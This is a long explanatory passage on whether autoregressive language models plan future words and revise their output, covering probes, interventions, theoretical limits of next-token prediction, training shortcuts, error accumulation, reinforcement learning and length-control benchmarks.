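# Can large language models plan and revise their own output?

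## How a language model writes, and what planning and revising would mean

A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Most of them write from left to right, one small piece of text at a time, and do not go back to change what they have written. People seldom write this way. Someone drafting a letter may know the last sentence before writing the first, or cross out a word before anyone else sees it. Researchers disagree about whether language models do anything comparable, partly because they define planning and revising differently.

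In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave language models the words "Someone who handles financial records is". A good continuation is "an accountant". The model writes the article before the noun, but the article's form depends on the noun, so to write "an" for the right reason, the model must in effect already have selected "accountant".

### The generation loop

A model reads and writes *tokens*, which are usually words or pieces of words. In one *forward pass*, the network runs the text so far through all its layers and computes, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. *Text Generation*, a set of lecture slides by Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues (2024), describes writing as a loop that starts with some text, picks a next token according to these probabilities, appends it, and repeats with the longer text. Models that work this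 way are *autoregressive*.

Picking the token is a separate step from computing the probabilities. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token. Another common rule, sampling, draws a token at random, weighted by the probabilities, which is one reason the same question can get two different answers. Suppose that after "is" the model gives "an" a probability of 0.6 and "a" a probability of 0.3. Greedy decoding produces "an", while sampling produces "a" about three times in ten, whatever noun the network had represented internally. If "a" is picked, the next forward pass must continue from "is a", for instance with "bookkeeper", or with "certified accountant", which keeps the noun by putting an adjective before it.

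The generation loop never deletes or replaces a token, and the model bases each new prediction on all the earlier text, including any mistakes. Engineers can write separate software that does the revising instead of the model. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024), for example, mentions a wrapper that checks the output for errors, backtracks and tries something else.

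### Where work can happen before a token appears

Inside the network, each token position has its own list of numbers, called the *hidden state* or *residual stream*, which the layers update one after another. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by the AI company Anthropic in 2026, the hidden state at the first layer holds little more than the identity of the token at that position. By the final layer, a single matrix multiplication can convert it into a score for every possible next token. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of component that make these updates. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process information within one position, and attention layers move information between positions.

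Attention carries information only from earlier positions to later ones. For every token, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the newest token's query with the keys of the earlier tokens to score how much each of them matters, then blends their values according to those scores. The model keeps the keys and values in memory so it doesn't have to compute them again. In an example from Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher and author, the model processes the prompt "Time flies" and stores keys and values for both words at every attention layer. Once the decoding rule picks "fast" as the next word, only that word has to go through the layers.

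Real Python's reference page for programmers, *key-value cache (KV cache)*, notes that a token's key and value never change once the model has computed them. After the model writes "is", therefore, both the word and what the network computed about the sentence at that point stay fixed. The model can only reinterpret the sentence at a new position.

This leaves two places where a model can work on "an" before it appears. One is the stack of layers in the current forward pass, at "is", and the other is the stored states at earlier positions. For example, the network may already have computed something at "records" about jobs that involve record-keeping, and the pass at "is" can collect it through attention. Later passes are known to use information from earlier ones, and *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) investigates why.

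The model does a fixed amount of processing for each token, hard or easy, and stored states only partly overcome this limit. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) describes the hidden state at layer *k* and position *i* as a function of the states at layer *k* − 1 and positions 1 to *i*. Information therefore moves up a layer every time it moves to another position. In a 60-layer network, a chain of dependent steps can span at most 60 layers unless it passes through a written token. A longer text allows more of these chains in parallel, but not longer ones. Writing a token restarts the count because the token enters again at the bottom layer.

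### Four meanings of "plan and revise"

People use these words for at least four different things, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for another.

| What happens | In the accountant sentence | Before the token appears? | Before the user reads the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a later word | "Accountant", represented at "is", leads the model to write "an" and then "accountant" | Yes | Yes |
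| Switching candidates inside a forward pass | "Bookkeeper" leads in the middle layers, "accountant" has displaced it by the later ones, and only then does "an" come out | Yes | Yes |
| Drafting in a reasoning trace | Hidden notes try "a bookkeeper", reject it and settle on "an accountant"; the answer gives only the accountant | No | Yes |
| Retracting in the answer | "… is a bookkeeper. Wait, that is wrong: an accountant." | No | No |

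Planning a later word has the most exact definition, which Hanna and Ameisen split into two conditions. Given an input of *n* tokens, a model does *forward planning* if it has an internal representation of some token *t* that causes it to write *t* at position *n* + *k*, where *k* is greater than 1. It does *backward planning* if the same representation also causes it to write a context that suits *t*. In the example, the input ends at "is", the article is at position *n* + 1, and "accountant" is at position *n* + 2. The model does forward planning if a representation of "accountant" causes it to write that word, and it also does backward planning if the same representation causes it to write "an".

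Hanna and Ameisen call it planning only when both conditions hold. They illustrate this with "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may well represent "Austin" by the time it has read "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But the model would probably have written "is" whatever the city, so it has not worked backwards from "Austin" to choose the word before it.

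*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two terms a little differently. In that paper, forward planning means forming a representation that encodes something about a later word, and backward planning means using that representation to produce the words in between. The paper counts the planning as successful only if the representation helps to cause the later word and the words in between make that word more likely. Planning in this sense doesn't require a model to compare several routes to a goal or put steps in order, which is what most people would mean by planning a journey.

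Switching between candidate words is easy to confuse with ordinary progress through the layers. Researchers can translate the hidden state at each layer into the words it most favours, and these words change from layer to layer. The Anthropic study found that in the last few layers they generally become the token the model is about to output. A change from "accountant" in the middle layers to "an" at the end is therefore not a switch, since the model needs both words. A change from "bookkeeper" to "accountant" would be better evidence of one, because the two compete for the same place, but researchers would still need to know whether the model would ever have output "bookkeeper".

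A *reasoning trace* is the text that many current models write before their final answer, and users often do not see it. The model cannot change a token in the trace once it is written. If the trace contains "a bookkeeper", the model can correct it only by writing more, but it can still write "an accountant" in the answer. Maar and colleagues call this *explicit* planning, which consists of the model's own output, whereas *implicit* planning consists of hidden states. Explicit planning also escapes the limit on layers, since each written token goes through the whole network again. A user who reads only "an accountant" cannot tell which kind of planning produced it. A claim that a model thought before it answered could therefore mean that it planned in its hidden states before writing a token, or only that it wrote a trace before the text the user sees.

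Retracting a statement may show that a model can detect a mistake in text that is already part of its input. That ability is useful, but it requires no foresight.

### Probes and interventions

Hidden states are long lists of numbers, so nobody can see "accountant" just by looking at them. Researchers can look for it with a *probe*, a small predictor trained on hidden states. They might run a model on a thousand sentences about occupations, record the hidden state at "is" each time, and train the probe to guess the noun that the model goes on to write. If the probe also guesses well on sentences outside its training set, the hidden state at "is" contains information about the coming noun.

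Even if a probe can predict a later word from the model's hidden state, the model may not use that information. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its output many tokens ahead, yet the task requires no planning. A further problem with the accountant prompt is that it mentions financial records, so a flexible enough probe could pick up that phrase from the hidden state and work out "accountant" by itself. Wu and colleagues note that probes are known to overestimate what a model represents when they learn to do the task on their own.

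In an *intervention*, researchers deliberately change the hidden state and see what happens to the output. They might weaken the representation of "accountant" at "is", or replace it with that of "bookkeeper", before the model continues. If the noun changes, that is evidence of forward planning. If "an" also becomes "a", the representation was influencing the words leading up to the noun, which is backward planning. If nothing changes, the model wasn't using the information, at least at that position. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) builds this test into its definition of planning, which requires an internal feature to both encode the future token and influence it.

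Probing a model and intervening on it can give very different results. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, had open models from three families complete rhyming couplets. In the largest model of each family, probes could read the coming rhyme from the hidden state at the line break, but replacing that state had next to no effect on the rhyme in any model except Google's Gemma-3-27B. The other models kept relying on the state at the last word of the first line, which sets the rhyme sound. From the probes alone, a researcher would have concluded that all three of the largest models had a plan at the line break.

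Interventions can also mislead. A strong enough intervention may disturb a model in ways unrelated to the concept being tested, so a careful experiment includes a control. Hanna and Ameisen, for example, applied the same intervention to randomly selected features. And if intervening at one position has no effect, the model may keep the same information somewhere else, as the couplets show. Still, unlike a probe, an intervention can test whether a representation affects the model's behavior.

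### Improvising or looking ahead

Course notes from Calvin University say that autoregressive generation is limited because it can't "look ahead" or plan the ending before writing the beginning. On this sceptical view, a model writes whichever article is more likely given the text so far, usually "a", and then picks a noun to fit it. Lindsey and colleagues expected to find something like this, which they call "pure improvisation", when they examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhymes, but they found evidence of planning instead.

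Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft made the best-known early argument for the sceptical view in "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" (2023), which reports experiments with an early version of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. They were impressed overall, but they also found failures, which Bachmann and Nagarajan list as arithmetic, summarisation, and writing poems and stories. They linked these failures to the way the model writes. A model that produces each word without working ahead does well when the next word follows fairly naturally from the ones before. It struggles when the right early word depends on something later, as in a poem whose first line has to fit its last, or a sum whose result must be written before any intermediate step. *Beyond Autoregression* (2024) cites Bubeck and colleagues, among several others, for the statement that next-token predictors are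 ill-suited to planning tasks.

These failures are good evidence that GPT-4, when answering immediately, did not plan well enough for those tasks. They are weaker evidence about autoregressive models in general, because they came from one model in 2023, and a wrong sum may have more to do with the limited number of layers than with an inability to represent a later word.

Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues, whom Maar and colleagues quote, make a related argument that doesn't depend on any particular model. They hold that a system that takes constant time over each token cannot do principled reasoning on its own. That seems fair for long reasoning packed into a single token, but having "accountant" ready before writing "an" is a much smaller task. Maar and colleagues reply similarly that people are limited planners too, but still plan ahead when they speak.

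The opposing view starts from what good prediction involves. The probability of "an" after "is" equals the combined probability of all the continuations that begin with "an": an accountant, an auditor, an experienced bookkeeper and so on. The people who wrote the training text presumably often had the noun in mind when they wrote the article. A model cannot reliably get the article right, then, unless its prediction somehow reflects which nouns are likely. Bachmann and Nagarajan set out the general form of this defence, which is the chain rule of probability:

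P(r₁, r₂, r₃, …) = P(r₁) × P(r₂ | r₁) × P(r₃ | r₁, r₂) × …

The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of each token given the tokens before it. Any distribution over texts can be written this way, including the distribution of texts by people who planned every line. A perfect next-token predictor would reproduce that distribution, so writing one token at a time does not in itself prevent a model from producing text like theirs.

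Training can also encourage the network to prepare for later words, because it reduces errors at later positions as well as the current one, and those later positions draw on earlier hidden states. The state at "records" can therefore come to hold information that is useful only several words later. Wu and colleagues call this *pre-caching*. Their alternative explanation is *breadcrumbs*, in which the state holds information that is useful for the very next word and happens to be useful later too. The accountant sentence is an easy case because "accountant" is immediately useful for choosing between "a" and "an". A rhyme eight words away is much less useful for choosing the next word.

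The argument from good prediction is incomplete, though. A model might predict "an" correctly just because it has learned that "an" tends to follow "financial records is", without representing any noun. The chain rule also guarantees only that a suitable predictor exists, not that training will find it. Bachmann and Nagarajan constructed a simple task with one step that needs foresight. Models trained on it with teacher forcing, the usual method, in which the model always sees the correct earlier text, did no better than guessing at that step.

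## What theory says next-token prediction can and cannot do

The chain rule of probability guarantees that a perfect next-token predictor exists, even for texts whose first word depends on the last. Suppose an answer must open with its own word count, and only two answers are acceptable, "Three short words" and "Five words make this answer", each with probability 0.5. A perfect predictor first gives "Three" and "Five" a probability of 0.5 each. After "Three", it gives a probability of 1 to "short", then to "words", then to the end of the text. The product is 0.5 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 0.5, which matches the probability of the three-word answer. The same calculation works for the five-word answer.

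This model always writes an answer of the length it states, but that length is set only when the first word, "Three" or "Five", is drawn at random. Before the draw, the model needs only the right total probability for each opening word. If there were three acceptable three-word answers and one five-word answer, all equally likely, "Three" would need a probability of 0.75, because three of the four answers start with it. A correct word count at the start of an answer therefore does not prove that the model chose the answer in advance.

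Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, work out exactly how the future enters a next-token probability. They compare autoregressive models with *energy-based models*, which give each complete text a single score and turn the scores into probabilities by dividing by a total over all possible texts. The two kinds of model match one to one. In the autoregressive version, the score *q* for writing token *y* after the text *s* is

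q(s, y) = r(s, y) + log Σ exp q(s′, z)

Here *r* is the immediate reward for the token, *s′* is the text with *y* added, and the sum is over every possible next token *z*. Each score in that sum contains a similar sum over the token after it, and so on to the end, so the second term covers every possible ending. In the example with four answers, the second term is log 3 after "Three" and log 1 after "Five", which gives the odds of three to one. Blondel and colleagues conclude that an autoregressive model can look ahead if training finds the right scores. Their result does not show how a network would compute those scores.

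### When the right probability costs too much

Nobody could compute these sums by listing the possible endings, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ continuations of just five tokens. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the probability that a text ends in the word "love". A model can quickly compute the probability of any one text that ends this way, but the total requires adding the probabilities of all such texts. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) makes the general point that computing the next token's probability can take little compute even when imposing a condition on the whole text is hard.

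Trained models avoid the sum by estimating its result. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes an autoregressive model as a sampler that uses learned probabilities in place of exact ones, which would take too much computation. According to Miranda (2026), in *Why Energy-Based Models?*, autoregressive and energy-based models handle the same computational burden differently. The autoregressive model does a small calculation over the vocabulary for each token, while the energy-based model requires a single enormous calculation over all texts.

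For some texts, no easily computed estimate is good enough. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, consider sentences such as "The prime factors of 3127 are 53 × 59". A program can easily produce them by picking two primes, multiplying them and filling in the sentence. A model that writes from left to right has to write the product first and then factor it. For large enough numbers, factoring the product is infeasible, on the usual assumption in cryptography that factoring is hard.

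*Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) proves a broader result using logic puzzles. Each text consists of a formula followed by true-or-false values that satisfy it. For example, 1101 could follow the formula (A₁ or not A₂ or A₃) and (A₁ or not A₄), meaning that A₁, A₂ and A₄ are true and A₃ is false. Checking such a text is quick, but to write one, a model must compute the probability of the first digit from the formula alone. For any formula, Lin and colleagues construct a related one that always has a solution, but has a solution beginning with 1 if and only if the original formula can be satisfied. Anyone who could tell whether the first digit has a nonzero probability of being 1 could therefore tell whether the original formula can be satisfied, and no fast general method for doing that is known.

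Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, a model's size would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the text to get these probabilities right, even to within a constant factor, however much data and computing power went into its training. This result concerns the hardest formulas as their length increases without limit, so it has little bearing on predicting the next word in a letter. But it does show that a model of practical size can be unable to compute the next-token probabilities that the chain rule guarantees exist.

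Lin and colleagues also found that a model can get around the limit by writing hidden text before the visible text. It can then produce any set of texts for which a short proof of membership exists, including the puzzles with their solutions. Hidden text after the visible text doesn't help. In the prime-number example, the model could write down 53 and 59, multiply them, and then write the sentence. This is drafting in a reasoning trace, and it works here because the model chooses the number. If a user supplies a large number, the model still has to factor it.

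Ordinary requests can raise the same difficulty. In *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) ask what a model should do when its text must satisfy some condition, such as never containing the word "malaria". Their ideal is to take the model's usual distribution, discard every text that breaks the rule and scale up the probabilities of the rest. Deleting "malaria" from the options whenever it comes up does not achieve this, because the model would still write "This proliferation of mosquitoes raises the risk of" as often as before, and then have to avoid the word at the last moment.

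Suppose that 10% of texts begin with "the mosquitoes", that 80% of these go on to mention malaria, and that no other texts do. If we discard the texts that mention malaria, 2 mosquito texts remain for every 90 others, so the opening should appear only about 2% of the time. Backward planning would produce this drop in the opening's probability. If we instead delete the word "malaria" only at the last moment, the opening still appears 10% of the time.

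Kim and colleagues tested the opposite kind of rule by having Google's Gemma-2B write 30-token texts that had to include "amazing". Without enforcement, the model used the word in only 0.23% of texts. A simple sampler that added "amazing" as the final token if it had not yet appeared always satisfied the rule, but its distribution was far from the ideal, with a divergence of 6.06 (zero would be a perfect match). Their method, GUARD, trains a model to approximate the ideal and then generates complete drafts until one passes, which reduced the divergence to 0.633. Generating drafts with the original model until one passed would have matched the ideal exactly, but would have taken roughly 435 drafts for every text accepted.

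Some conditions are easy to meet, such as requiring a text to start with certain words, because the model can continue from them. However, Kim and colleagues prove that no efficient autoregressive model can match the ideal for every condition that is easy to check unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe.

### What a fixed number of layers rules out

A model can also be unable to compute a probability because the calculation needs more consecutive steps than one forward pass has layers. How often this happens is not obvious, because some tasks that look sequential have a shortcut. For example, about ten layers are enough to follow a chain of 1,000 links if the first layer joins neighbouring links into jumps of two, the next joins those into jumps of four, and so on. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) reports a proof along these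 lines, in which the number of layers needed grows only with the logarithm of the chain's length.

Another example is parity, the task of saying whether a row of zeros and ones contains an odd or even number of ones. Someone doing it by hand would probably go along the row one digit at a time and keep a running result. According to *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025), a shallow transformer (the kind of network behind most language models) can instead combine all the digits at once through attention and then work out the parity. So a model with 60 layers isn't limited to problems that a person could solve in 60 steps.

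Many computations have no known shortcut of this kind, and for these, writing out intermediate steps helps. Bachmann and Nagarajan cite work by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, among others, showing that transformers can express more computations if they write such steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. With enough steps, they can in principle carry out almost any computation. The standard model for comparison is the Turing machine, an abstract computer that follows a finite set of rules for reading and writing symbols on an unlimited tape. *PENCIL* (2025) shows that a next-token generator can imitate any Turing machine by writing one token per step. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbol it writes and the direction it moves. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) also compares the generation loop to a Turing machine, since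 every new token becomes part of the input for the next.

These results describe what a suitable generator could do with unlimited text, but an ordinary trained model may not do it reliably. They also don't support the idea that a model plans before it writes, because the extra power comes from tokens the model has already written.

### How training can hide the need to plan

A model may fail to learn the right probability even when the computation is small and fits in the available layers. Bachmann and Nagarajan showed this with the graph puzzle mentioned earlier. A *path-star* graph has a central node with several arms. The model receives the graph's connections in shuffled order, along with the central node and the node at the end of one arm, and has to write out the path between those two nodes.

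A graph might have centre 7 and two arms, 7→3→9→4 and 7→1→8→6, with its edges listed as 8→6, 7→3, 9→4, 7→1, 3→9, 1→8. If the goal is 6, the answer is 7, 1, 8, 6. The only difficult step is choosing 1 rather than 3, and even that is easy when working backwards from the goal, because 8 leads to 6 and 1 leads to 8. With teacher forcing, however, the model receives the correct earlier nodes while it learns to predict each later one.

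| Node to predict | What the model sees in training | Easiest way to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The graph, the centre 7 and the goal 6 | Trace the arm back from 6 |
| 8 | The same, plus the correct node 1 | Look up the connection that leaves 1 |
| 6 | The same, plus the correct nodes 1 and 8 | Look up the connection that leaves 8 |

The lookup is simple, so the model learns it quickly. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the *Clever Hans cheat*, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from its trainer. Once the model has learned the lookup, only the first choice still trains it to trace a path, and the model gets no credit there for getting some of the steps right. If it needs five steps in a row and could use any of ten routines for each, there are 100,000 combinations, and one with four correct steps scores no better than one with none.

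Experiments support this. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained transformers, including a pretrained GPT-2, and Mamba, which has a different architecture, on as many as 200,000 graphs. The models fitted their training examples perfectly. On new graphs of exactly the same shape, they found the right path about one time in *d*, where *d* is the number of arms. When given a random first node, the models nearly always followed that node's arm to its end, even if it led away from the goal. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) also reports chance-level results and finds that the first node is hard to learn even in isolation.

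Bachmann and Nagarajan tried two remedies. First, they had the model write the path backwards from the goal, so that each step was a lookup that required no foresight. Even models trained from scratch then did well. The second remedy was *teacherless* training, a form of multi-token prediction that replaces the correct answer in the input with copies of a dummy token. Without earlier nodes to look up, the model has to work out the entire path from the graph. This worked on some of the easier graphs, but in most cases the models could not fit even the training data. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), an earlier paper by Frydenlund, also notes that the method did not work consistently.

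Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect, but did not test, that the same thing happens with stories. A novel may present a conflict, then a backstory, then a resolution that depends on the backstory. The author has to decide on the backstory first, whereas a model can learn to predict the resolution from the text before it without learning to set it up.

Frydenlund (2025) argues that the task is too fragile to support such general conclusions. He confirmed that small transformers failed at the standard version, even on graphs with nine nodes. But they could learn the task with ordinary teacher forcing after modest changes, such as hiding or replacing some of the correct earlier nodes during training. To predict a node when the one before it is hidden, the model has to trace more than one connection, which is practice for the first choice. Frydenlund concludes that models need to learn the task in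 smaller parts, and that too much help during training prevents this.

His methods worked less well as the graphs got larger, so he hasn't shown that teacher forcing is a good way to teach search. But his results are enough to answer the claim that the standard method could not teach this task at all. Path-star is strong evidence that an easily learned shortcut can keep a model from learning to look ahead. Ordinary text gives a model many other chances to learn this, and results on these graphs can't show how often it does.

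### Do small errors add up?

Yann LeCun's argument against autoregressive models concerns how they generate text rather than how they are trained. Suppose a model makes a mistake at each token with probability *e*, and any mistake ruins the answer. An answer of *n* tokens is then right with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which falls exponentially as the answer gets longer.

| Error rate per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
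|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The arithmetic is correct, and the problem is real for tasks such as copying out a long number. But the argument depends on strong assumptions. In Bachmann and Nagarajan's formal version, there is exactly one right answer, and every departure from it counts as an error. Most questions have many good answers, so a model that writes "a bookkeeper" where the reference text has "an accountant" may not have made a mistake.

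The formula also treats errors as independent, with the same rate for every question. Suppose instead that the model makes no errors on half of all questions and makes errors on 2% of tokens on the rest. The average error rate is still 1%, but the model gets about half of its 1,000-token answers completely right, instead of one in 23,000. We therefore can't work out how many long answers will be correct from the average error rate alone.

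Most importantly, the formula assumes that a model can never recover. Suppose a model goes off track with probability 0.01 at each token, but once off track gets back with probability 0.1. It will then be on track about 91% of the time (0.1 ÷ 0.11), at both the thousandth token and the ten-thousandth. That might be good enough for a story, but in a proof the model would also have to find and withdraw the faulty step, or leave that to a wrapper like the one mentioned earlier. That wrapper is part of Bachmann and Nagarajan's reply to LeCun, which is that a model may have learned a good plan and merely fail to carry it out.

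Errors can also make further errors more likely, because a model trained only on correct text has had no practice at continuing from its own mistakes. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes how this problem, known as *exposure bias*, can cause one error to lead to many more. The true success rate could therefore be higher or lower than the formula predicts, and only measurement can show which.

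Two recent theoretical results show that errors need not build up just because a model writes one token at a time. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) builds a next-token predictor from a text compression method. When texts are sorted alphabetically, those with the same opening are adjacent, so subtracting two cumulative probabilities gives the probability of that opening. Dividing the probability of the opening plus one more token by the probability of the opening alone gives that token's probability. Because every token comes from the same distribution over complete texts, any error in that distribution counts only once. An earlier method estimated each token separately and risked a new error each time.

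Cao and Vempala study a setting closer to ordinary training, in which a recurrent network carries a fixed-size memory from one token to the next. They assume that training minimises the network's next-token loss, and prove that, given the opening of a real document, its next *k* tokens are almost impossible for any test of limited size to distinguish from real text. The network has to be larger for larger *k*, but not for longer documents. They present this as an answer to the worry that errors accumulate.

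The theorem explains how learning to predict one token could produce text that stays coherent over many, but it has limits. Each test begins after genuine text, so the theorem does not directly cover what happens after the model has generated thousands of tokens itself. The bound on the network's running time also grows faster than exponentially with *k*, and real training may not find the best network of a given size.

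Some newer systems run a hidden state through several steps without writing any tokens, and a version of LeCun's worry applies to them too. Hong (2026), in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, studies what happens when such a system predicts its next hidden state from its own previous prediction. The outcome depends on whether each step shrinks or amplifies existing errors. In one example, each step shrinks them by a tenth but adds new error. The mean squared error is 1 after the first step and 4.29 after eight, and it levels off near 5.26. If each step instead leaves existing errors the same size, the mean squared error reaches 8 after eight steps and keeps growing linearly. If each step amplifies them, it may grow exponentially.

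Hong also proves that a perfect next-token predictor can drift in this way. In his construction, the drift affects only a part of the hidden state that the output layer does not use, so the next token is still correct. But good next-token predictions alone do not guarantee that a model could carry on a long chain of reasoning in its hidden states.

### Rewarding the whole answer

After training on correct text, many language models go through *reinforcement learning*, in which they write their own answers and training makes high-reward answers more likely. The reward can depend on the finished answer alone. This weakens the objection to teacher forcing, because the model now has to continue from its own early choices during training, and those choices can affect its reward.

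Tsilivis and colleagues trained transformers on the parity task, using rows of 50 digits. Some training answers were long, giving the running result after every digit, and the rest were short, giving only the final result. When 25% of the answers were long, the models learned to write long answers correctly but did no better than chance on short ones. Under greedy decoding they always gave a short answer, so they were right about half the time, even after millions of examples. Reinforcement learning then raised their accuracy to 100% after a small number of further examples, and their answers grew from 1 token to 50.

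A short calculation shows why this happens so fast. Let *p* be the share of long answers. After writing the first result, the model continues with weight *p* and stops with weight (1 − *p*)/2, because only half of the short answers begin with that result. Greedy decoding therefore continues only if *p* is above one third, roughly the threshold Tsilivis and colleagues found in their experiments. Now suppose that long answers start at 25% of the total and that training keeps only correct answers. All of the long answers remain, along with half of the short ones (37.5% of the original total), so long answers make up 40% of what is left. In this idealised case, one round is enough to cross the threshold, and each further round doubles the odds of a long answer.

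The models learned to work out parity by writing out the steps, as some of their training examples did, rather than in a single step. Tsilivis and colleagues stress that the original obstacle was the number of examples needed, not a lack of layers. For the path-star task, this suggests that a reward for reaching the goal would not help much if the model still had to name the first node straight away, since that reward gives it little more information than teacher forcing did. If the model sometimes traced the path backwards in its notes before answering, that behavior would be much easier to reinforce.

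Blondel and colleagues describe the same process mathematically. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for straying too far from the original model. With that penalty, the best possible distribution gives each complete text a probability proportional to

(original probability) × exp(reward)

This is an energy-based model, and training fits an autoregressive model to it. If the reward is zero for texts that obey a rule and minus infinity for all others, the formula gives the ideal distribution of Kim and colleagues, the one that avoids mentioning mosquitoes as well as malaria. Reinforcement learning thus pushes a model to take the end of a text into account when writing the beginning. The exact probabilities are still just as hard to compute, so the result remains an approximation.

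In *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning*, Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) argue that training on a model's own answers also teaches it to handle errors that build up, which teacher forcing never does. But they say the reward is only a single number per answer, and that maximizing it makes the model's probabilities less accurate. In the word-count example, a model could get the highest reward by always starting with "Three", although the correct probability of that word is one half.

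## Tests that ask for a set length or number of lines

Models often miss when people ask for exactly 50 words or a seven-line poem. They can miss for several reasons, most of which have little to do with planning. These requests look like a good test of planning because anyone can check the result, and a writer with the whole answer ready ought to know how long it is.

To write a 50-word description of a lighthouse, a model has to recognise what counts as a word and keep a running count. It also has to divide the words among the description's parts, perhaps 20 for the building, 20 for the keeper and 10 for an ending, and finish its last sentence on the fiftieth word without cutting it short or padding it. Yuan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *From Sub-Ability Diagnosis to Human-Aligned Generation*, call these abilities identifying, counting, planning and aligning. They measured each separately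 in GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-32B, and estimated how much each contributes to the models' length errors.

| Ability | How the researchers tested it | Share of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | The model marks a running total at wider intervals, such as every 16 words; they subtract the identifying error | 48.1% |
| Identifying | The model numbers every word of a text; they subtract the error it makes when every word is just the letter A | 44.5% |
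| Aligning | They compare the target with the length the model has counted when it stops | 7.48% |
| Planning | The model gives each part of its answer a number of words; they compare the total with the target | 0.0% |

The planning test is easy. A model passes if its allotments add up, as 20 + 20 + 10 = 50 does, and even the worst of the four was off by only 0.33%. The test does not check whether the model would actually use 20 words on the keeper, or whether its hidden states contained anything about the ending. So the 0.0% shows only that models rarely make mistakes when allotting words in a written plan. Writing the plan first reduced the final length error for three of the models but increased it for GPT-4o mini.

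Yuan and colleagues divided the total error in proportion to the four separate measurements, so the exact shares also depend on the assumption that the errors add up. They can instead cancel, because undercounting makes a text too long and stopping early makes it too short. Still, the gap between the first two abilities and the other two is so wide that a different method would probably not close it.

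### Words, tokens and lines

Many tokens are not whole words. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, "tried" becomes "tr" and "ied", and "pacts" becomes "p" and "acts". The number of forward passes therefore differs from the number of words. If 50 words take 65 tokens, a model that stopped after 50 tokens would be about 12 words short. To count words, it has to work out which tokens start a new word.

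Yuan and colleagues found that models count words more accurately than tokens, even though they write one token at a time. The identifying error was about 12% to 15% for words and 13% to 24% for tokens. Yuan and colleagues conclude that models track length by meaning more than by the steps of generation. The difference probably also arises because ordinary text has spaces between words but doesn't mark where tokens begin and end.

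Models are not always more accurate with word targets than with token targets. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, asked three small models to summarise government reports at set lengths. Llama-3.1-8B missed its word targets by 33 words on average and its token targets by 109 tokens, but two Qwen3 models did slightly better with tokens. Character targets add another difficulty because a model may receive "aluminum" as one or two tokens rather than as letters, so it can count the letters only if it has learned how many each token contains.

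Lines and sentences are easier to count than words. A line ends with a line break and a sentence usually ends with a full stop, so the model can attend to these boundary tokens from later positions. There are also fewer units to count. If a model had a 2% chance of miscounting at each unit, it would count seven lines correctly 87% of the time, but 50 words only 36% of the time. A line can also be any length, so the model can fit the rest of a poem into the last one.

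Xiao and colleagues found that when Qwen3-8B was asked for a set number of sentences between 5 and 30, it wrote exactly that many in 36% of its summaries. When the target was between 100 and 400 words, it came within ten words of it only 6% of the time.

Newer models have largely solved tests that ask for a set number of sentences. An April 2026 version of NC-Bench's *Matches sentence count* scores 118 models on five such tasks, with partial credit. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 100%, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99.9%. Among older models, an early version of GPT-4o scored 72% to 74%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 66%. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 got these scores without their reasoning modes, so they did not need a long written draft to get the number right.

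### Writing the count into the text

If poor counting causes most of the errors, supplying the count should remove them. Xie and Lee (2025) tested this with a countdown in *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs*. They prompt the model to write, before each word, how many words remain, as in "5 The 4 lamp 3 turns 2 all 1 night 0". Software then removes the numbers. To keep count, the model only has to subtract one from the last number it wrote.

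One of their tests was MT-Bench-LI, a set of varied questions that each come with a required length. The paper's abstract reports that the countdown raised GPT-4.1's strict compliance from below 30% to above 95% and beat a draft-then-revise method. The detailed results are less dramatic, though still large:

| Method, with GPT-4.1 | Exactly the right length | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 9.7% | 4.84 |
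| Repeated revision, about eight rounds | 67.4% | 5.78 |
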